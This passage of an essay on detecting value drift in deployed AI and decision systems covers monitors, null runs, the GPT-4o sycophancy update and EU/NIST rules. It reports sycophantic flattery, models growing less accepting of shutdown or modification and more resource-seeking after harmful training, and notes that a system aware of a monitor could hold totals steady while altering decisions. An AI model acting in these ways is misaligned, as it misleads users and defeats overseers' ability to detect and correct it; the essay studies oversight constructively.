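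Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to controlled variations, because the observer in the theorem already knows how the person would respond to every variation. The variations help because the office adds an assumption that the theorem doesn't supply. It assumes that a system that puts more weight on cost would have no reason to approve a claim merely because someone had typed it. This assumption seems safe, but it is still normative.

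The system's stated reasons are also evidence. If "income not proven" used to appear in a tenth of refusals and now appears in half, the office has reason to examine how the system reads payslips. But stated reasons are outputs too, and a plausible one may have had no effect on the decision. The office can test this by adding clear proof of income to a refused application and checking whether the system still refuses it. Guo also tested whether written reasons affected the rating, by having one model version rate the critiques of another. Human explanations have similar limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

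Known changes to the system may be the most useful evidence, because they don't come from its behavior. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining the old and new versions of a language model separately can't show why they differ, and that an explanation should also connect the difference to what the developers did between versions. They recommend asking both versions the same fixed questions, using placebo controls to separate the effect of a specific change from general drift, and testing whether a supposed cause can produce or reverse the new behavior.

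Suppose the office knows that its vendor installed new document-reading software and a new language model in the same week. It can restore the old document-reading software and keep the new model. If most of the 24 newly refused claims in the replay become approvals, the new document-reading software is the likely cause. As a placebo, the office can reverse a third update that shouldn't affect decisions, such as a change to the letters' appearance. It should also try reversing the changes together, because two changes may cause a problem only in combination. The office can't run these tests if the vendor won't disclose what it changed.

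Ciaperoni and colleagues count a difference as a change in behavior only if it passes a set threshold on a chosen metric, so someone has to name the value before the investigation starts. In their invented example, a medical chatbot recommends immediate help in 85 percent of urgent cases, then 90 percent, then 20 percent after an update. With a threshold of 10 points, only the drop to 20 percent counts. Without a predefined metric, the office can use the same methods in a different order. After an alarm, it describes the change, turns the description into a metric, and tests that metric on claims it did not use to write the description.

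### Alarms only for harmful changes

Many alarms would not require this work if a detector could ignore harmless changes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, 2024) describes a detector that raises an alarm only when a model's errors seem to have increased. It doesn't need to be given the correct answers once the system is in service.

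Its designers first choose an error function, which gives the size of the mistake for any prediction and correct answer. They train a second model to predict from the facts of a case how large the first model's error will be. Using past cases with known answers, they then find a level of predicted error that separates the large errors from the small ones reasonably well. Once the system is in service, the detector tracks the share of cases above that level. It calculates a cautious lower estimate of the current rate of large errors, L, and a cautious upper estimate of the original rate, U, and raises an alarm when

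L > U + ε.

Here ε is the increase in large errors that the designers are willing to tolerate.

The second model doesn't have to be accurate. In tests on four public datasets, including house prices and credit applications, it explained less than 30 percent of the variation in errors, but the chosen level still caught between 40 and 90 percent of the large errors, and usually no more than a quarter of its flags were wrong. Amoukou and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit set in advance, provided that cases with small errors don't become more likely to be flagged after the system goes into service. They found that realistic conditions violated this assumption only slightly, but an office couldn't check it without the correct answers.

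This detector is more relevant because a change in the kinds of claimants would not normally set it off if the error rate stayed the same. But it requires deciding in advance what counts as an error, so it is no longer metric-free. Suppose that of the 120 additional refusals, 90 are of people who were entitled to the money and 30 are of people who weren't. If every wrong decision counts equally, the system makes 60 more errors a month, or 3 percent of all claims. If only wrongful payments count, it makes 30 fewer. If a wrongful payment counts five times as much as a wrongful refusal, the system has also improved. With a tolerance of 3 points, the detector would not raise an alarm under any of these definitions.

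A more basic problem is that the detector can't detect value drift, except by chance, if the decision rule changes while the same kinds of people keep applying. The second model receives only the facts of each case and predicts where the original system would go wrong, so a new rule doesn't change its predictions. Amoukou and colleagues note that the system's own confidence could replace the second model, and that might respond to a new rule. The earlier method they build on uses the correct answers and would detect any new rule that caused enough additional errors. An office watching for harmful drift would probably have to get those answers by investigating a sample of claims every month.

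### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

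OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term user feedback. In it, OpenAI promises better training, more user testing before release and a wider range of evaluations. The account doesn't mention that anyone had expressed doubts before the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gives a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

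Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it calls "vibe checks." Some were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but according to the company none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI went with the favorable figures over the staff's vague warning, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

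OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no metric for it. Comparing the model's behavior with the written policy could have revealed the problem when the existing metrics did not.

How much weight the testers' unease should have had depends on whether the possible fault is one that users would dislike. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of faulty updates and 20 percent of sound ones. Their unease raises the probability of a fault from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose users then like the update in a trial, as they do for 80 percent of sound updates. If the possible fault is one that users dislike, so that only 20 percent of faulty updates pass the trial, the good result lowers the probability to 8 percent. But if the fault is flattery, perhaps 80 percent of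 faulty updates pass too, and the probability stays at 25 percent.

The percentages are invented, but they show why the favorable user ratings deserved little weight. A good score on a metric is weak evidence against a fault that improves that metric. Under the earlier rule, OpenAI should have delayed the release at any probability of a fault above 10 percent if a missed fault is nine times as bad as a needless delay.

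The case looks easier in hindsight than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and neither account records how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they were uneasy about every update, their unease couldn't distinguish the bad ones from the good. Nor can anyone tell from a single famous failure how many false alarms a company would have to accept to prevent it.

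The warning may also have been more specific than OpenAI admits. The Decoder, relaying a New York Times report, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone judged the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management put engagement figures first. If that is accurate, the team had identified the right value before the release but lacked the authority to stop it, so a better monitor would not have helped much.

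OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behavioral problems block a release on the strength of people's impressions, even when the metrics looked good. Later in 2025, OpenAI claimed in its GPT-5 safety report that it had made "significant advances" in minimizing sycophancy. The August 2025 benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues used for comparison was less favorable to one GPT-5 chat model.

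A purely statistical alarm would probably have added little in April. OpenAI intended the update to change the model's personality, so its answers were bound to differ from the old ones, and the same was true of earlier updates. The testers' unease was useful because they knew how the model was supposed to behave. A description in words, such as "The new version agrees with users more often", might have helped more than a statistical alarm because staff could have checked it against the Model Spec, as long as the software that wrote the description did not share the model's fault.

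### Naming the value afterward

Metric-free monitoring arguably only postpones the choice of a value, since someone has to name one eventually. The delay may be worthwhile because the alarm directs people to changes they would not have thought to look for.

If officials at the benefits office read 50 of the month's 920 refusals at random, only about six or seven will be among the 120 additional ones, and nothing will distinguish them from the rest. If the office also runs the month's claims through the old version, it can pick out 50 refused claims that the old version would have approved. Officials can then look for what those claimants have in common without having to guess beforehand that it would be job gaps.

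The office does not have to predict which value will change, but this gain is smaller than it may seem, because it must still decide, in much broader terms, which kinds of change it will be able to see. People chose the fields, the baseline, the detector and the threshold. This influenced what the alarm would flag, and officials will never see a change that those choices hide.

Waiting until after the alarm also has a drawback, because officials who know the result can choose the most convenient explanation for it. "The system has become better at spotting fraud" is more comfortable than either of the alternatives. Officials who have to name a metric in advance have less room to do this, or to blame the coding, as Mid Staffordshire did.

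The office can limit the problem by deciding how it will judge the alarm before anyone opens the files. It could state, for example, that it will reject the fraud explanation if caseworkers find fraud in fewer than half of a random sample of the newly refused claims. It should also decide in advance who will make the final judgment and by what date. If the final judgment is that the system has come to penalize job gaps unfairly, the office can add the approval rate of people with job gaps to its named metrics, much as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

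## Testing the monitor and putting it into service

If the benefits office's monitor raises no alarm for a year, the decision rule may have stayed the same, or it may have changed in a way the monitor can't detect. The office has to test the monitor to find out which changes it would miss.

### Null runs, inserted changes and bounds on silence

In a null run, the office applies the monitor to decisions in which nothing has changed and counts the alarms. It could mix the claims from two past months and split them at random into two artificial months. With a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, about 50 of 1,000 such shuffles should cause an alarm, and a much higher count would point to an error in the monitor. Shuffling also removes the ordinary differences between real months, such as a holiday or a new caseworker, so the office should run the monitor on real quiet months too. Quiet months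 are scarce, so this second test can miss a high false-alarm rate. Over 24 monthly comparisons, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 15 percent would still have more than a one-in-four chance of raising at most two alarms.

A null run also has to use the same numbers of cases as the monitor in service. For example, *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a monitor for banks' AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The monitor turns each agent's written reasoning into an embedding, averages 500 approved examples as a baseline, and measures how far the average of the latest 100 has moved from it. Setting the threshold by splitting the 500 examples into halves and measuring how far apart their averages fall by chance would make it too low, because an average of 100 fluctuates more than an average of 250. The squared distance expected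 by chance between averages of n₁ and n₂ cases is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, which is 0.008 for the two halves and 0.012 in service.

In a monitor that tracks a single number, this mismatch would raise a false-alarm rate of 5 percent to about 11 percent. These embeddings have 128 numbers, and the chance fluctuations in so many numbers add up to nearly the same total every time, so increasing that total by half almost always pushes it over the threshold. In the simulation, the monitor flagged unchanged agents about 90 percent of the time. The problem disappeared when Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold by repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100.

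After the null run, the office inserts changes of known size. It can take a past month, turn a chosen number of approvals into refusals, and record how often the monitor raises an alarm. A common benchmark is the change that the monitor would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The alarm threshold accounts for 1.96 of these, and the other 0.84 is the margin needed for random variation to leave the result below the threshold only one time in five. If the office compares one month with the month before and tests each group separately, the benchmark is as follows.

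| Inserted change | Smallest fall in approvals detected 80% of the time | Extra refusals a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher on all 2,000 claimants | 4.3 points | 87 |
| Harsher on the 1,000 with irregular work records | 6.3 points | 63 |
| Harsher on 50 refugees | 27 points | 14 |
| Harsher on a trait unrelated to anything in the record | Not detected at any size | – |

The figure for refugees is higher than the 19-point fall that triggers an alarm, because a true fall of exactly 19 points would trigger it only half the time.

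After a month without an alarm, the office can also state how large a change may have gone undetected. Suppose the approval rate goes from 60 to 59 percent. The 90 percent confidence interval for the true change runs from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 1.6. The office can then say that approvals probably haven't fallen by more than 3.6 points, or about 71 claims a month, which is more informative to an overseer than "no drift detected." But this bound applies only to the overall approval rate. Janssen's theorem rules out a useful bound on every kind of change at once, so the office needs a separate bound for each kind it cares about.

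### Kaplan's test with known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan's preprint is the fullest example of this kind of testing. He used two small models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Each model answered three sets of questions. The first set, on self-interest, had 30 questions, each worded six ways. They were about whether the model would turn down resources or access its task didn't require. The second set was about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and the third consisted of harmful requests it ought to refuse. Another language model classified the answers.

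For the null test, each version of a model answered every question twice. Two sets of self-interest answers from the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Across all three sets of questions, the difference was statistically significant in 3 of 120 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 6. When the classifier rescored 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time, so nearly all the noise came from the models. Adding questions would therefore improve the measurement more than a better classifier would, but halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

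This null test did not include differences between servers, an ordinary source of variation. When Kaplan ran the unmodified model on different servers, its results differed by up to about 3 points. An office whose vendor moves its system between servers would have to include such moves in its null runs.

He inserted drift by training copies of the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, replacing a rising share of correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, so that the effects of training itself would not count as drift. The table shows how much the share of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions fell.

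| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | – |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | – |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift until the harmful share reached 90 percent. Kaplan calculated that when the share was 75 percent, any change was within 3 points in either direction. That bound does not apply to Qwen with reasoning off, so an office that changes such a setting needs a new one.

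Very little reasoning was enough to hide the drift. At a harmful share of 75 percent, 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, removed about four-fifths of it. Less than 2 percent of replies had unacceptable reasoning followed by an acceptable answer, so the model didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions. Reasoning may have this effect because the harmful training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Kaplan has not tested this explanation.

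A preliminary run shows why relying on an overall score is risky. The run covered seven dimensions of behavior, including whether the model stuck to a correct answer under pressure and whether it reported its own errors. After fully harmful training, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the score for accepting oversight by about 16, although the second fall was only borderline significant. If all seven dimensions had counted equally and the other five had stayed the same, those two falls would have lowered the overall score by about 5 points, too little for that run to detect.

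Kaplan had picked the two dimensions for their large changes, which chance had probably exaggerated, so he then wrote new questions for both. On the new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18.

His instrument is a calibrated set of named metrics. He chose the dimensions and decided which answers were acceptable, keeping only questions whose right answer he thought no reasonable reviewer would dispute. An office can use his procedure without adopting his values, but it has no equivalent list of dimensions to check one by one.

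Two of his other measurements are closer to metric-free monitoring, but neither alone could identify the harmful training. The first was how often Qwen used up its allowance of text before answering. The unmodified model almost never did, but this happened at least once on 30 percent of questions after training on correct advice and on 40 percent after training on harmful advice. The second was a reading of the model's internal activity that other researchers had developed as a sign of power-seeking. Training on correct advice shifted this reading, and harmful content shifted it further by about half as much. A monitor based on either measurement would have raised an alarm about both kinds of training. The office should therefore insert harmless changes as well, such as a new layout for the application form, to learn how many alarms they cause before it puts its own monitor into service.

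These results come from a single author, who tested two small models with drift he created deliberately. He did not test updates by a commercial provider, which most offices have to worry about. The jump at 90 percent also depends on one training run at each share from 90 to 99 percent, although the runs agree.

### Changes that the testers imagined

Inserted changes can only test a monitor on drift that someone has thought of, and more careful measurement doesn't fix this. In two simulations from 2026, monitors performed well on drift that their own designers had invented.

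de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated a financial system that makes 400 decisions at each step. Every decision falls into one of eight categories, one of which is prohibited. Their monitor compares the observed shares of the eight categories with the expected ones:

M = 1 − JS(observed, expected) / ln 2.

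JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It ranges from zero for identical distributions to ln 2 for distributions that don't overlap. M is therefore 1 when the decisions are exactly as expected, but it can also be close to 1 when they aren't. If the benefits office's approval rate falls from 60 to 54 percent, M is still 0.997, so the office would have to use null runs to set its threshold instead of judging by how close M is to 1.

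In the simulation, decisions shifted only among the permitted categories for the first 70 steps of drift. Prohibited decisions then became more common, and a violation occurred when they reached 10 percent. With false alarms limited to 5 percent of runs without drift, the monitor raised its alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for a simple count of prohibited decisions.

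Most of that advantage comes from the 70 steps the researchers built in. If prohibited decisions had increased from the start, the simple count would probably have done about as well or better, because changes in the other seven categories would not have added noise to it. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to drift that appears among the watched categories before any violation. They also warn that M misses harm that leaves the shares unchanged. They propose comparing M with simpler methods, including the population stability index, on real records of violations, and say they would narrow or revise their design if M added nothing.

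Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated an inventory of 17 agents. One agent failed a test, and they injected drift into that agent and the six that depended on it. The monitor flagged all seven and none of the other ten. The simulation used no language model. Random vectors stood in for embeddings of the agents' reasoning, and the researchers simulated drift by moving those vectors a fixed distance in a new direction.

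The seven agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold, while the unchanged ones scored about 0.6 to 0.9 times the threshold. The researchers tried only one size of drift, so the result doesn't show how small a shift the monitor could detect. The monitor's measure grows roughly with the square of the shift, so halving the shift would cut the signal to about a quarter. The monitor also compares only averages, so opposite changes for two groups of claimants could cancel out.

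Both simulations show only that the monitors work for the kinds of change their designers imagined. The office can reduce this weakness by asking people who did not build the monitor to choose the inserted changes and keep them secret until the test is over. It can also test the monitor on real past changes. For example, a monitor for detention decisions could run on ICE's records from early 2015, when the agency stopped recommending bond, and a monitor for paper reviews could run on the successive model versions that Guo compared. Real changes are a better test because nobody designed them to suit the monitor, but they include only changes that somebody eventually noticed. Even a monitor that passes every test may fail in service, because a system or operator aware of it may keep totals steady while changing individual decisions.

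### What the monitor needs in service

The office first has to log every case with its decision and the software version, instructions and settings that produced it. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend a log of the agent's reasoning, actions and output that nobody can alter unnoticed. They suggest keeping it for the bank's usual retention period, typically seven years. However, their log identifies each input only by a hash, a short code calculated from the file. A hash can reveal that a file has changed, but nobody can use it to replay a case or work out how the system treats claimants with irregular work records. To monitor drift, the office has to keep the case itself, which means storing claimants' letters and medical details for years and restricting who can read them.

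The log should include the final decision as well as each component's output. In another simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, 200 credit-scoring components each treated applicants with the same score alike, so each passed its own fairness check. But the components gave lower scores to people with little credit history because estimates for them were less certain. The gap in approval rates between two equally creditworthy groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. A monitor that checked only whether each component followed its rule would have missed the growing gap.

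Someone other than the operator also needs access to the log. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, this is the bank's risk department, which is separate from the business that runs the agents but part of the same bank. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work for the bank Santander, acknowledge that an institution testing its own controls has an incentive to find that they work. At a minimum, they want hypotheses registered in advance, outside academics free to publish whatever they find, and regulators with access to the raw records. The New York settlement went further in one respect by giving data directly to lawyers for the people in detention, and those lawyers discovered the breach.

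The public record of baseline resets should also include every change to the threshold. Suppose a manager tired of alarms raises it from 1.96 to 3 standard errors. The chance of detecting a true 5-point fall between two months drops from about nine in ten to six in ten, and nothing in the monitor's later output shows why it raises fewer alarms. The office should repeat the test with inserted changes after each adjustment and publish both sets of results.

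A new version of the underlying model is the hardest case for baselines. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent, discard its old baseline and build a new one from the new version's behavior, with people checking at least a tenth of the examples. They would do this because embeddings of the new version's reasoning may not be comparable with the old ones. But if the new version has different priorities, those priorities become part of the baseline, and reviewers would catch the change only if they considered the new reasoning unacceptable. Before building a new baseline, the office should replay its stored cases through both versions and have officials judge the differences.

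Finally, someone must be responsible for answering alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose two levels of response. If a result is above the threshold but no more than one and a half times as high, a person reads a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while it continues to work. If the result is higher, or the first alarm is still unresolved after a set number of days, the agent stops. Most false alarms therefore lead to a review without stopping the agent. In a benefits office, though, stopping the system could leave people without money, so the second level should transfer claims to caseworkers or to the previous version of the system. The person responsible should also have to write down their answer to each alarm and the evidence for it, so that others can notice if the same excuse recurs, as it did at Mid Staffordshire.

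### What Article 72 and NIST ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to monitor those systems after release. Under the current wording, published in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must collect and analyze data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime." The data must allow providers to judge whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

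Those requirements do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of this year's amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives December 2, 2027, as the new starting date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date. Some public authorities have until August 2, 2030, for certain high-risk systems, according to *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL.

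The amendments also weakened the instructions for monitoring. The original text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a legal act setting a template for monitoring plans and listing what they must contain by February 2026. The Commission now has until September 2, 2027, to issue guidance with a template.

Article 72 covers only part of what the benefits office would need. It requires data but doesn't specify a record of each case and decision, and it leaves the monitoring to the provider without giving outsiders access to the results. It doesn't mention baselines or thresholds. Under the Act, this monitoring is meant to find out whether a system needs corrective action, and other articles deal with serious incidents and enforcement, but Article 72 sets no deadline for responding to an alarm. It also exempts sensitive operational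 data held by law-enforcement authorities, which could matter for a tool like ICE's if the agency using it counted as a law-enforcement authority.

The article also does not require monitoring beyond named metrics. A provider could track accuracy and a few other chosen metrics and argue that it had complied. Metric-free monitoring would fit the article, since a change in how a system treats similar cases could be relevant data on its performance. But unless the coming guidance recommends such monitoring, a provider would have to adopt it on its own initiative.

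The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, comes closer to the idea but imposes no duties. Its report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. One of the three purposes it gives for monitoring is to track "unforeseen outputs and drift," which seems hard to do entirely with figures chosen in advance. Yet each of its six categories of monitoring starts from a quality that someone has already named, such as whether the system works as intended, resists attack or follows the law.

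The workshop participants described most of the gaps that the benefits office would face. They said that logs were hard to collect from systems spread across many computers, and that monitoring needs baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review. One said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly, and another asked who could act on it. A third wondered how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance after so many failures. Rao and colleagues record these concerns without recommending solutions. Their open questions include whether existing metrics are sufficient or new ones are needed, but not whether a monitor could work without a predefined metric.
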